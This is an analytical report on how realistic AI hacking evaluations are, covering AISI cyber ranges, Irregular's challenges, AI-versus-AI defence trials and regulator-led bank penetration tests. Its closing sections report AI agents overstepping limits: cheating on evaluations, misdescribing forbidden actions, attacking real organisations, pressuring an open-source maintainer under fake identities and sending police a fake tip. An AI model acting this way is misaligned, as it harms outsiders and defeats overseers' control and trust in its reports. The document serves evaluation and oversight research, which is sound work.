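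Someone solving even the hardest security puzzle knows it has a solution, but an intruder on a real network doesn't know whether a particular machine has any usable weakness. The intruder may also need to link dozens of steps across several machines, and a clumsy attempt at any step could alert someone.

### 300 servers, 30 flaws

A single vulnerable server is a step closer to reality. *The Emergence of Autonomous Penetration Capabilities in Large Language Model-Powered AI Systems* (Luo, Dai and colleagues, 2026) reports tests of 19 models on 300 such servers built for the study. The models' success rates ranged from 10.7% to 69.3%.

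They used 30 publicly documented flaws in free software, each of which lets an attacker run commands on the machine. They put each flaw on ten servers. Five of these also ran one service with no known flaws, and the other five ran three such services. The agent received the server's address, a statement that the test was authorised, and standard tools, including a library of ready-made exploits. To succeed, it had to open a working command session on the server within limits such as 40 minutes or 40 steps.

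Google's Gemini 3 Pro Preview scored highest, followed by Claude Opus 4.5 at 68.0%. Both date from 2025, and newer models have overtaken them. The extra services made little difference. Across all 19 models, the average success rate was about 39% on the servers with one sound service and 36% on those with three.

The 69.3% is the share of servers that Gemini broke into at least once in three tries. Its success rate on a single try must have been lower, unless all three tries on each server had the same result. If every server was equally hard and each try was independent, the single-try rate would be about 33%.

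The 300 servers also repeat the same flaws, with each flaw appearing on ten servers. A model that can exploit a flaw on one server can probably exploit it on most of the other nine, so the effective sample size is closer to 30 than to 300.

Every server in this test had a serious flaw, which is its biggest difference from reality. If only one real server in twenty had such a flaw, an agent that could break into 69% of the vulnerable servers would break into about 3.5% of all servers.

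The exploit library also contributed to the results. Gemini could exploit a flaw that became public about three months after its training data ended, because the library contained a module for it. The test therefore measures how well a model recognises a weak service and picks the right tool, and many real intruders work the same way. The test stops at the first foothold, and Luo and colleagues note that a damaging attack would have to go further, past decoys and active defences.

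### The Last Ones and Cooling Tower

A cyber range can test what an attacker does after first gaining access. AISI's range The Last Ones simulates a 32-step attack on a small company network, from reconnaissance to full takeover. AISI estimates that a human would need about 20 hours to complete it. In April 2026, Mythos Preview became the first model to finish all 32 steps, which it did in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for Claude Opus 4.6, the next best model.

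Cooling Tower is a seven-step attack on an industrial control system, which runs machinery in a plant. Mythos Preview couldn't complete it in April, but the model got stuck in the ordinary IT part of the range, so AISI did not conclude that it was bad at attacking industrial equipment.

The table shows how many runs each model completed on these two ranges and on Zero Energy, the network the Astra models broke into. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* gives the first results for GPT-5.5, and Help Net Security gives the May figures.

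| Range | Model | Completed attacks |
|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, April | 3 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, May | 6 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | GPT-5.5, first test | 2 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | GPT-5.5, May | 3 of 10 |
| Cooling Tower | Claude Mythos Preview, April | None |
| Cooling Tower | Claude Mythos Preview, May | 3 of 10 |
| Zero Energy | GPT-5.6 Sol | None |
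| Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 |

Mythos Preview's rise from three to six successes in ten runs on The Last Ones could be luck. Even if the true success rate were one in two both times, the counts would differ by three or more in about a quarter of such comparisons. The later results are harder to put down to chance. The Decoder's *open weight models now match frontier cyber performance* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Mythos 5 nearly complete the whole simulation.

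The Last Ones contained a weak route that its builders had planted. Neither range had active defenders, and models were not penalized for setting off alerts. AISI therefore concluded from the April result that Mythos Preview could attack at least small, weakly defended networks once someone had given it access, but it could not tell whether the model could also attack well-defended ones.

### Zero Energy

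AISI built Zero Energy to be a harder target. It represents the IT network of an invented company that does sensitive commercial research. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, reports that AISI spent five months designing, building and securing it. The security firm SpecterOps helped build it, and the NCSC reviewed the design.

The most important change is that nobody deliberately left a way into the network. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) describes the aim as testing whether a model can find and exploit a route by itself after experts have reviewed the network's design. To succeed, a model had to find a weakness that the builders and reviewers had missed. The owners of a real network don't know where their remaining weaknesses are either.

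Failures on a range like this are hard to interpret, because the network might have no usable route through it. GPT-5.6 Sol never got through, and that result became informative only when the two Astra models did, which showed that a usable route existed.

GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs, taking a median of 15.4 hours and 5 hours 18 minutes in the fastest. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 runs that finished, taking a median of 42.6 hours. An infrastructure fault cut its twelfth run short. Some news coverage compared the five-hour run with the five months spent building the network, but Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out that this compares passing a test with building it. A human team's time on the same network would be a better comparison.

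Twelve successes in twelve runs are consistent with a long-run success rate as low as about 76% on this network. They are much weaker evidence about other networks. If most of the runs relied on the same mistake by the builders, the 23 successes would be closer to one discovery repeated many times.

According to AISI, the models also formed hypotheses, ran experiments, and built or repaired their own tools, none of which it had seen on its ranges before. This is better evidence of ingenuity than the results from practice machines.

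### What the caveats change

A setup error gave the models more access to internal systems than AISI had intended. The models had no passwords, but they started roughly where an intruder with a foothold in the network would. The runs are therefore good evidence that the models could take over this network from inside, but not that they could have broken in from the internet.

How far a model gets can depend heavily on the access it starts with. The consulting firm Booz Allen tests models on a cyber range and scores them using network traffic and system logs instead of the models' own claims. The Next Web's *A cheap piece of software erased Booz Allen’s own AI threat ranking* reports that four models took full control of the network's domain, but only Claude Mythos did so without a stolen employee login.

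However, the error can't easily explain the difference between the models on Zero Energy, because GPT-5.6 Sol presumably had the same head start and still failed every time. Starting from inside is also realistic for some attackers, although AISI didn't mean to test that scenario. The next version of the range will test the two starting points separately.

AISI also tested the models without the safeguards that normally make them refuse or limit help with hacking. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) states that the results don't reflect performance with those safeguards on, as in public use. A criminal using the public version would probably get less out of the models. Turning the safeguards off suits authorised testing better, because an agent that refuses the job finds nothing, as happened with two agents at Stanford. OpenAI offers approved security users a version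 with fewer refusals.

Zero Energy's network was smaller than most companies' and had no cloud systems or real users. Thesis9 observes that its size could make the task easier or harder, because a smaller network takes less time to explore but has fewer ways in. Real users add weaknesses, such as reused passwords and clicks on deceptive emails, so their absence may have made Zero Energy harder to break into than a real company of the same size.

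Zero Energy had automated security controls but no team watching the network or responding to the attack. AISI therefore can't tell whether either model could have avoided detection or kept its access on a live network.

### Real software

Tests on real software avoid a weakness shared by all ranges, whose builders choose the target's flaws or at least its layout. Irregular, a security company that tests AI models, worked with OpenAI to assess GPT-6 Astra on FrontierCyber, a set of 226 challenges using current, off-the-shelf software and hardware. Each challenge has a verifiable goal but no planted flaw. Some require finding a new vulnerability, and others require exploiting a known one in a realistic configuration.

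Irregular reports that GPT-6 Astra solved 86 challenges, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol.

| Predicted difficulty | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 14% | 63% |
| Medium | 15% | 30% |
| Hard | 17% | 39% |
| Elite | 0% | 0% |

The difficulty labels are predictions, and below the top level they weren't very accurate. GPT-6 Astra did better on the hard challenges than on the medium ones, and GPT-5.6 Sol did about equally well on all three lower levels. The elite label did predict difficulty, however, and Irregular concluded that the model's abilities did not extend to successfully attacking fully hardened targets.

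GPT-6 Astra also found previously unknown flaws in a widely used database, a common browser's JavaScript engine and an up-to-date mobile device. The model can't have memorised solutions to these, but the test conditions were sometimes easier than real ones. For example, the browser ran without its sandbox, a barrier that confines hostile code, so an attacker would have needed a second flaw to take over an ordinary browser.

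These challenges mostly leave out the rest of an attack. Irregular's CyScenarioBench covers some of it with longer scenarios. GPT-6 Astra solved nine of the ten scenarios at least once, including one that no OpenAI model had solved before.

AISI describes a hardened network that was breached every time, which seems to conflict with Irregular's account of hardened targets that were never breached. Both may be right. A product that thousands of people have attacked for years can be very hard to break into, but a network of such products can still be breached because of how someone connected or configured them. There is also no agreed threshold for calling a system "hardened".

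The difference matters for how OpenAI rates its models. OpenAI rates a model's cyber ability "Critical" if the model can either develop working exploits for unknown flaws in many hardened, real-world critical systems, or devise and carry out new attacks on hardened targets given only a high-level goal. AISI believes its results support a "Critical" rating for both Astra models, particularly under the second condition. Irregular's unsolved elite challenges are more relevant to the first.

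### Live networks

A live network contains things that the builders of a simulated one might forget, such as old machines, odd configurations and people at work. Published tests of AI agents on live networks are rare. The Stanford trial is the best known, but its defence wasn't realistic.

AISI has also used AI agents to test its own cloud infrastructure, a kind of system that Zero Energy lacked. The agents found misconfigurations in a time-limited exercise, and the methods that took more human effort gave more conclusive results. The exercise, which AISI presents as a case study, shows that agents can find real faults in a working organisation's systems, but it doesn't provide a success rate to compare with those from the ranges.

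### Tests with defenders

Very few published tests put an AI attacker against an active defender, and most of those defenders are also AI agents. The public literature on language-model attackers seems to include no test in which a human security team could respond as it would to a real intruder.

*Synthetic APTs* has the largest set of results, from 20 experiments on two cyber ranges. Claude Opus 4.6 was always the attacker. The defender was either Opus 4.6 or alias2-mini, a much smaller model from Alias Robotics, whose staff led the study. The defender had 30 minutes to secure the network before the attack began, and the two then competed for about five and a half hours.

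One range simulated a technology company and the other a healthcare provider and a government agency. The attacker won all ten experiments on the company network and none on the other, where the defenders held out or the two sides reached a stalemate. The study attributes the difference entirely to the layout. An attacker with a foothold could move fairly freely around the company network, while the other network had strict barriers between its parts.

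The results suggest that the defender also mattered. On the company network, the attacker took over an average of 4.6 machines against Opus 4.6 and 9.8 against alias2-mini. The distinction between winning and losing was also unclear. Two attacks each took over two machines but were scored differently. The one on the company network counted as a win for the attacker, although the defender had confined it to the edge of the network. The one on the other network counted as a successful defence because the breach came after the defender's session had ended.

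The ten successful defences are weaker evidence for AI defenders than they look. In the group's earlier work, an attacker facing no defender needed about four hours to take over the company network and about 48 hours to take over the second network. A five-and-a-half-hour attack on the second network would therefore probably have failed even without a defender. In one experiment, the defender never noticed the attacker making more than 80,000 password guesses, yet the attacker still failed to take over the network.

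Detecting an attack did not reliably stop it either. The defenders took between 8 minutes and more than two hours to notice the attacker, and in three experiments they never did. In one run on the company network, the defender detected the breach within 21 minutes but still lost four machines. In the earlier work, defenders cut attackers' success by between 0% and 55%.

These attackers weren't very realistic either. None used the standard methods of hiding, such as disguising their traffic, even when imitating groups known for stealth. This presumably made the defenders' jobs easier.

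The monitoring software may also differ from what companies use. In *Closing the Sim-to-Real Gap*, Prinos and Brush (2026) observe that leading commercial products for detecting intrusions on individual machines now include AI components that make their own decisions. They built a framework for testing AI agents that configure such a product. A range with free monitoring tools and fixed rules could be easier or harder to attack than a company with one of these products, and finding out which would require testing both.

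Evasion should be measured separately, because a model can get better at breaking in without getting better at hiding. In Irregular's tests, the newer GPT-6 Astra did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol on real software and long scenarios, but their success rates on short evasion tasks were nearly the same, at 52% and 51%. Results from an undefended range could therefore exaggerate how much more dangerous the newer model is to a company with good monitoring.

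### Too high or too low?

The absence of defenders makes an attacker look stronger and can hide differences between attackers. GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra both scored 100% on the undefended Zero Energy range, but their median attack times were 15.4 and 42.6 hours. If a security team had a 5% chance of catching and removing the intruder in each hour, a 15.4-hour attack would finish undetected about 45% of the time (0.95<sup>15.4</sup>), and a 42.6-hour attack about 11% of the time.

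The 5% is invented, and the calculation assumes that the models would behave as before. A model that knew it had to stay hidden might avoid noisy actions, which would lower its risk of detection each hour but lengthen the attack. AISI's ranges gave the models no reason to try this, so their behaviour there is a poor guide to how quietly they can work.

Other test conditions, most clearly limits on time and computing, make the attacker look weaker. If AISI had stopped its runs after 40 minutes, as Luo and colleagues did, GPT-6.2 Astra would have scored zero on Zero Energy. With Stanford's ten-hour limit, it would have failed at least half the time. On The Last Ones, models kept making progress up to the limit of 100 million tokens (the units of text a model processes), and AISI expected more progress beyond it. GPT-5.6 Sol failed on Zero Energy, but AISI notes that more time, more tokens or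 different instructions might have changed the result.

Poor tools can also hold a model back. Claude Sonnet 5 came 15th of 18 models in Booz Allen's ranking, scoring 13 to Claude Mythos's 80, but The Next Web reports that the ranking no longer held once a cheap piece of attack software was added. In their own trial, Luo and colleagues attributed most failures by the strongest models to limited or misused tools rather than weak reasoning. The Astra models also had no internet access on Zero Energy, so they couldn't look up documentation or download software as a real attacker would.

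AISI calls its Zero Energy results "a floor, not a ceiling". That fairly describes what the models can do on a similar network that nobody is defending. But 100% is not a floor for their success against a defended company, because a good security team could push the rate well below that.

The two kinds of error don't predictably cancel out. More computing might let a model finish an attack it had abandoned, but it wouldn't help a model that defenders had already removed from the network. To learn which error is larger, testers would have to run each model on the same range with low and high computing limits, each tested with and without defenders who respond.

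## How realistic are official stress tests on live systems, and what can AI add?

Regulators ask banks to undergo some of the most realistic simulated attacks. These are red team exercises, though they are called threat-led penetration tests. Specialists study the groups likely to attack a firm, then secretly attack its live systems as those groups would.

British regulators have run such tests since 2014 through the CBEST programme. The European Central Bank (ECB) published a similar framework, TIBER-EU, in 2018 and revised it in January 2025. That month, the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) began to apply, making the tests compulsory for some financial firms. Article 26, reproduced in Advisera's *DORA Chapter 4 Article 26*, requires these firms to test live production systems at least every three years, though a regulator can change the interval. According to the ECB's *TIBER-EU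 SSM Implementation Guide* (2025), the firms include banks that authorities have designated as important to the whole financial system.

### From threat report to repairs

The ECB's *TIBER-EU Framework* (2025) allows up to six months for preparation. The firm lists its critical functions and the computer systems that support them, and sets at least one "flag" for each system, a goal such as gaining access to confidential data.

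An outside intelligence company then spends about four to six weeks working out who might attack the firm and how. It looks for leaked passwords, vulnerable software and revealing posts by employees. The firm chooses at least three of the attack scenarios the company proposes. Together, these must threaten the availability of a service, the accuracy of data and the secrecy of information. One scenario may go beyond known threats, so testers can try methods they expect attackers to use in future.

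The attack itself lasts at least 12 weeks. The Bank of England's *CBEST Threat Intelligence-Led Assessments*, the guide for British firms, suggests about 14 weeks, but that includes planning and review. Both programmes use adaptive tests. The ECB tells testers not to treat the scenarios as "a prescriptive playbook" and to look for another route when something blocks them.

Once the attack ends, the firm tells its defenders about it. The testers write a report within four weeks, and the defenders compare it with their logs to see which of the testers' actions they detected. The two sides then replay the attack step by step and discuss what the testers could have achieved with more time. They also explore attacks that the testers didn't try. This joint work must finish within ten weeks of the attack.

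Finally, the firm writes a repair plan that gives the cause of each weakness and names who will fix it. The test has no pass or fail result. British regulators follow the repairs for six to 12 months or longer, on top of the nine to 12 months that an average CBEST project takes.

### Who knows and who attacks

Under the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/1190* (2025), which sets the detailed standards for DORA, only a small control team inside the firm normally knows about the test. The team includes people senior enough to hear about any alarm and stop colleagues from, for example, calling the police.

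Firms may be tempted to make themselves look good, so the Bank of England asks testers to report any firm that tips off its security staff, leaves vulnerable systems out of the test or presses the testers for a favourable report.

CBEST testers must work for a company that the Bank of England has accredited. The company must employ people with certificates from CREST, a professional body, including one for managing simulated attacks and another for carrying them out. In the EU, Article 27 of DORA requires firms to use testers "of the highest suitability and reputability" with expertise in threat intelligence, penetration testing and red teaming (reproduced in Hannes Snellman's *Art. 27 DORA*). Some firms may use their own staff, but the largest banks, which the ECB supervises directly, may not. A firm that can't find fully qualified testers may hire others if it takes extra precautions.

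These requirements are strict mainly because a mistake on a live banking system could interrupt a service, destroy data or expose customers' information.

### How the official tests compare with research

The table compares the official tests with the Stanford trial, in which ARTEMIS competed against professionals, and with Zero Energy, AISI's hardest simulated network.

| Part of realism | Official bank tests | Stanford trial | Zero Energy |
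|---|---|---|---|
| Target | Live systems behind critical functions | Live university network | Purpose-built network |
| Defenders | Security staff who don't know about the test | IT staff who knew and let flagged actions through | Automated controls but no security team |
| Starting knowledge and access | A detailed intelligence report, plus help if the testers get stuck | A student-level account | Access to internal systems but no passwords |
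| Time | At least 12 weeks in the EU | Ten hours | Median of 15.4 hours for GPT-6.2 Astra |
| Attacker's behaviour | Covert and based on likely attackers | Open search for weaknesses | Pursuit of a goal, with no reason to hide |

The bank tests are more realistic on most of these points, especially the defenders. But the difference in time is smaller than it looks, because the twelve weeks are calendar time and must cover at least three scenarios. Each scenario gets about four weeks if they run one after another. That is still long enough for a tester to wait days between noisy actions, which is impossible in a ten-hour trial.

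Starting access is harder to judge because the control team can help testers who get stuck. This help, called a "leg-up", might be information about a system or a way into the internal network. It partly makes up for testers' limited time and methods. The ECB says leg-ups should not give testers a flag or switch off a security control, and testers must record each one.

A test that uses a leg-up into the internal network doesn't show whether an outsider could have got in. The setup error on Zero Energy left the same question open.

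The tests also continue after events that might end a real attack. If the defenders catch the testers, the control team looks for a way to continue the test in secret. As a last resort, the testers and defenders can work together, for instance by letting the testers resume after each detection. This joint work counts towards the 12 weeks, so some of that time may not be covert.

Some attacks are off limits in official tests. CBEST tests may exclude physical attacks and attempts to overwhelm a service with traffic, and testers may have to stop just before a destructive step. TIBER-EU permits physical break-ins with safeguards, but testers may not bribe, threaten or blackmail employees. A large firm may also leave out some critical functions, since the ECB suggests a maximum of about ten per test.

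### What the regulators publish

The Bank of England's *2025 CBEST Thematic* (2025) summarises 13 assessments. Testers exploited many basic weaknesses, including unpatched systems, weak passwords, passwords saved in spreadsheets and poorly tuned monitoring. Some helpdesks did little or nothing to check callers' identities.

The summary counts 469 "successful tactics", or about 36 per assessment. It gives no number for unsuccessful ones, so readers can't calculate a success rate. It also doesn't report how many tests reached their goals, how often defenders caught the testers or how many leg-ups the testers needed. Regulators have good reason to keep each bank's weaknesses secret, but totals for all 13 assessments would reveal little about any one firm and would let outsiders judge whether defences were improving.

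The tests are too rare to track a firm's security closely. The ECB calls them "snapshots rather than comprehensive assessments". It gives cost and effort as the reasons for the usual three-year gap, though it doesn't publish figures. Twelve weeks of attack every three years covers about 8% of the time, and a firm may replace much of its software between tests.

### What officials have said about AI testers

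The British and European rules define testers as people with certain qualifications and experience, and set no separate conditions for AI agents. The Bank of England's guide describes penetration testing as a mix of manual and automated techniques, and requires certified people to sign off all major activities. So a certified tester could probably use an AI agent and take responsibility for its work, but the agent could not replace the tester.

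The Bank of England's 2025 summary discusses AI mainly as a danger. It lists AI-driven automation among the methods of highly capable attackers, and in its contribution the NCSC warns that AI makes deceptive emails harder to recognise.

The NCSC has been more enthusiastic about AI in government security testing. Witts (2026) reports in *Frontier AI Models Are An Opportunity For Security Teams To "Get Ahead" Of Threats* that Paul Chichester, the NCSC's director of operations, described the latest models as "democratizing pentesting and red teaming" within the British government. Chichester said they were finding weaknesses that would once have taken weeks or months to find. He was talking about government systems, so his remarks don't amount to approval for using AI in bank tests.

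The Bank of England urges firms to change testing companies between assessments, because different companies bring different methods, and it will question firms that don't. If the old and new companies rely on the same AI model, the change might bring less variety than the regulators expect. The 40-person trial suggests this could happen, because its AI-assisted testers followed a shared route.

### AISI attacks a copy of its own platform

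Two British government trials suggest what AI could add. In the first, described in AISI's *Finding Cloud Misconfigurations with Frontier AI*, staff spent two weeks using several models to look for weaknesses in the cloud platform that AISI's researchers use. They worked on a test copy that held no real data but had the same weaknesses and monitoring as the live platform. The simulated attacker started with an ordinary researcher's access and tried to reach other people's data or steal login details.

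Of the three methods AISI tried, the easiest to set up was having a coding agent read the platform's source code. This produced the most reports rated "high" or "critical", but an experienced engineer found that many were exaggerated or impossible to exploit. Some described trade-offs that AISI had made deliberately, and others overlooked protections elsewhere in the code. Sorting through the reports took so long that this method needed the most human time overall.

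The other two methods attacked the running copy. In one, an agent worked alone, and in the other, a security researcher directed the model and approved each action. Both found a serious flaw that let an ordinary user reach other users' data through a chain of five steps. One model found this chain for less than £150 in fees, and the whole project cost less than £1,000 in fees.

AISI's engineers thought a routine review would probably have missed the flaw. They are well placed to judge, but AISI didn't have a human team search for it without AI, so the trial can't show how much the models added. AISI also doesn't say how many false reports there were or how many hours staff spent checking them. That staff time may have cost far more than the model fees.

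A basic commercial alerting system flagged none of the autonomous agent's activity, while a more advanced one flagged some of it, including repeated attempts to obtain other access rights. A bank's test would also have shown whether the people receiving those alerts understood them and acted in time.

### 407 findings in government code

The second trial was larger but less like an attack. The Government Cyber Coordination Centre's *When AI Leaves the Lab* (June 2026) describes a month of weekly sessions in which teams from nine government organisations used AI to look for flaws in their public source code. The centre is a partnership between the NCSC and the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. The trial didn't test live defences, because the teams weren't trying to break into a network.

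They reported 407 findings. The critical ones included flaws that could let an attacker bypass a login, see private data or run hostile code. The organisations fixed all the critical weaknesses and found no sign that anyone had exploited any of the 407. Some findings were less useful because the organisations already knew about the weakness and had other protections in place. The case study doesn't include the number of critical findings or less useful ones.

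The teams controlled false positives in different ways. One used six AI stages in sequence, each challenging the previous one's conclusions. In one case, the system lowered a finding's rating after discovering a backup mechanism. A team member still checked every line of the results. Another team ran conventional scanners first, then had a model investigate their output, including whether several weaknesses could be combined into an attack.

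The model fees came to £13,000, or about £32 per finding. That excludes the pay of the people who built the tools, checked the results and made the repairs. If each finding took an hour to check, one person would need about 11 weeks to check all 407. The Government Cyber Coordination Centre warns that agents produce possible findings much faster than people can check them, and that poor filtering passes the work on to busy security teams.

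It also concludes that system design matters more than the choice of model. That may be true for searching code, where many models performed similarly, but the gap between models on Zero Energy suggests that long attacks depend more on the model.

### Using AI between official tests

These trials suggest that AI would be most useful between the official tests. Many of the weaknesses in the Bank of England's summary are ordinary ones, such as missing patches and exposed passwords. A firm that used AI to find and fix them first would leave its human testers more time for harder problems. The Bank of England also wants firms to check that their repairs work. AI could do this by repeating the original attack and trying variations on it, so firms wouldn't have to wait three years for the next full test.

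A staging copy would also let an agent carry out the destructive steps that testers must avoid on live systems, but any difference between the copy and the real network could hide a weakness or create a false one. AISI defines its cloud platform in code, which makes it fairly easy to duplicate accurately. A bank with decades-old systems and many outside suppliers would find it much harder to make an accurate copy.

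The trials provide less evidence about attacks that depend on people. Supplier compromise, deception of staff and malicious insiders were the most common scenarios in the 2025 CBEST tests. AISI's trial resembled an insider attack because the agent began with a researcher's access. But neither trial involved deceiving anyone, so a bank still has to test directly whether its helpdesk would give a stranger a new password.

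## Can an AI tester be kept within its limits, and can its score be trusted?

A criminal who wants a bank's data can start by breaking into one of the bank's suppliers. An authorised tester can't do that unless the supplier agrees, because the bank can only give permission for its own systems. Every lawful test is therefore somewhat less realistic than the attack it imitates. Loosening the scope would make tests more realistic but could harm people who never agreed to take part.

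Human testers who go outside the agreed scope can lose their jobs or face prosecution. Neither threat applies to an AI agent, so the system's owner has to rely on the agent's training, its instructions and the barriers around it. In 2026, AISI, Anthropic and OpenAI all reported tests in which these safeguards failed to keep an agent within its limits.

### Shortcuts in 475 runs per model

AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, published in July 2026, examined five models on capture-the-flag tasks, each with a scope and a set of rules. It defines cheating as an out-of-scope or explicitly forbidden action aimed at reaching the goal by a shortcut the task was not meant to permit. The label doesn't imply that a model meant to deceive anyone. All five models tried to cheat without being prompted to.

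The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* gives the rates, and The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* adds that each model had 475 runs. The intervals below are calculated from those figures and assume the runs are independent.

| Model | Runs with an attempted shortcut | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
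| GPT-5.4 | 14.1% | 11.3–17.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 12.6% | 9.9–15.9% |
| GPT-5.5 | 11.4% | 8.8–14.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 9.1% | 6.8–12.0% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 7.8% | 5.7–10.6% |

These rates count all attempts to cheat, including failed ones. Another language model searched the record of each run for attempts and may have missed some, so AISI treats the rates as minimums. Chance could explain much of the ranking, though the gap between GPT-5.4 and Mythos Preview is probably real. AISI found no clear link between how capable a model was and how often it cheated, and thinks the details of the model's training matter more.

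Models searched the internet for solutions, attacked machines other than the target, and probed the evaluation software for the answer. After a setup mistake made one task impossible, the model working on it tried to reach AISI's evaluation systems from an outside service, which set off a security alert. The attempt did no damage, but AISI says it could have succeeded against less secure systems.

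### What a shortcut does to a score

A model that finds a test's answer online has shown only that it can search. Its success probably won't carry over to a real attack, because nobody has published how to break into a particular company's network.

Shortcuts can distort scores most on the hardest tasks. If a model can properly solve 2% of a very hard set and gets another 5% through shortcuts, it will score 7%, but more than two-thirds of its apparent successes won't be evidence of the skill being tested.

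Discarding those runs doesn't give an exact score either. If a model solves 50 tasks out of 100, eight of them by shortcuts, its proper score could be from 42 to 50, because it might have solved some of the eight without the shortcuts. The evaluators would have to remove the shortcuts and run those eight tasks again to find out.

Some forbidden actions are ones a real intruder would take, such as attacking a neighbouring machine. A run that succeeds this way is a serious failure by an authorised tester, but it may be fair evidence of what a criminal could do with the same model. Attacking the scoring software, by contrast, has no counterpart in a real intrusion. Evaluators therefore need to know what each shortcut was, not just how often the tester cheated.

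Asking the model is not a reliable way to find out. AISI found that models described their attempted cheating as wrong less than half the time, and often presented it as allowed. Their visible reasoning was not much more reliable. According to The Decoder, Opus 4.7 showed no reasoning for 87% of its cheating actions, and GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning gave no sign of the forbidden action in 40% of cases. Sometimes a model considered whether a step would be cheating and then took it anyway.

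### Ten runs that reached real people

AISI's *Incident Report* describes a more serious case from the same month. AISI was comparing two cyber ranges, using seven models in a total of 122 runs. It had turned off the developers' safeguards against misuse, and it let the agents use the open internet because a capable human attacker could. In ten of the runs, AISI counted a total of 19 actions by agents that went beyond the intended scope and were aimed at real people and organisations.

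Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in nine of its 43 runs. GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35 runs, and the remaining five models took none in 44 runs. Nine in 43 is a poor estimate of how often Mythos 5 would do this again, because the runs affected each other. One agent left public messages offering to work with others on the same challenge, and later agents found and reused what it had left behind.

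In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public open-source project, using fake identities to pressure a maintainer into approving it. The maintainer refused. AISI has found no resulting harm, but it admits that in several cases harm was only narrowly avoided, and that this depended on an alert person rather than a technical barrier.

Some of the causes were AISI's own decisions. It had not told the agents to leave outsiders alone or avoid deceiving people, because earlier models had not seemed to need this. In some runs, faulty instructions led the agent to believe the task couldn't be solved within the scope. This can't fully explain the behavior, because agents also strayed in runs where they had everything they needed to solve the task properly.

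The behaviour began on 25 July, but AISI didn't notice it until 28 July, when its general security monitoring picked up unusual traffic. Staff then ended every run within an hour. AISI shut off internal access to the most capable models, contacted those affected and worked with GitHub, the site where the agents had been active, to clean up. It now plans finer network controls, monitoring that can block an action as it happens, and checks that each task can be solved by the intended route. Staff will have to justify internet access each time instead of granting it by default.

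### Anthropic's break-ins and the October report

AISI had deliberately allowed internet access, but in four incidents that Anthropic disclosed in July and September, the connection was a mistake. An outside partner had built the tests, and the instructions stated that Claude had no internet access. In seven runs of roughly 10 to 34 hours each, Claude models gained access to real systems. Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that had the same name as the fictional target.

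Anthropic's explanation changed between the two disclosures. In July, it described the incidents as closer to operational failures, because the models had repeatedly called the internet a simulation. By September, its researchers had rerun Mythos 5 from points partway through its incident, adding clearer signs that the systems were real. The model was more likely to acknowledge possible harm but behaved much the same, stopping only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic now blames biased reasoning and recklessness as well as the setup, and regrets relying so heavily on the model's own account of its beliefs.

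Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (9 October 2026) covers cases that the company calls significantly less severe than the earlier break-ins. Claude exploited a flaw on an outside server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, got around restrictions on protected or paid data, and evaded limits on its own browsing tool. Some of the websites belonged to US federal, state or local agencies. Anthropic notified the agencies and briefed the White House. It calls the impact minimal.

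One of these cases happened outside a hacking task. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic* (2026) reports that Claude Haiku 4.5 sent the Philadelphia police a made-up tip about an unsolved homicide while inventing and performing example tasks on randomly chosen webpages. Its instructions ruled out logging in, buying things and submitting anything destructive, but not submitting forms in general. A penetration tester's list of forbidden actions could easily have a similar gap. The police, who had flagged the tip as spam, called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable".

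Anthropic has since turned off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it confirms that its monitoring reliably catches such behaviour. The disclosure prompted the White House to direct AI firms to secure their systems, according to IANS's *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (2026).

Newer models may stray outside their limits less often. In a simulated capture-the-flag task that could not be solved within its scope, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with roughly 30% for Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. Even 30% would be far too high for a tester on a client's network, though Anthropic is unsure how well these results carry over to real systems.

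OpenAI has evidence that such rehearsals can mislead. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared how agents handle warnings, restrictions and obstacles in safety tests and in comparable real use. All six models did worse in the tests. Telling a model that it was being tested made no significant difference to its score, but telling it the test's correct purpose and telling it a wrong one had large, opposite effects. An agent that oversteps its limits in rehearsal may therefore behave better in real use. But an owner could also get a reassuring result because the agent had guessed what the rehearsal was for.

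### The European enquiries

The European Commission is looking into two of the summer's cases: Anthropic's first three break-ins, and an incident in which OpenAI's models escaped a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that both companies handed over documents voluntarily, but that the Commission's AI Office found them insufficient and sent formal requests for information in October. Its questions to developers cover outside evaluation, monitoring of how models are used, and security, including whether models run in environments they can't break out of.

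By 6 December, the Commission was still assessing the replies. Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, cites a Bloomberg report that formal investigations could open that month or be delayed until January. The Commission can fine a company up to 3% of its yearly sales for breaking the EU's AI Act.

It is disputed whether the Act applies. The Act exempts research, and some lawyers argue that this exemption covers both incidents because they happened during testing. People familiar with the Commission's plans told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as failures to assess risk during internal research. The wording of the exemption supports the lawyers' reading, but under that reading the Act would barely regulate tests that harm outsiders, which is when the public has most reason to want rules. Even if the lawyers are right, other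 laws still forbid entering a stranger's computer without permission.

### Safeguards and their cost in realism

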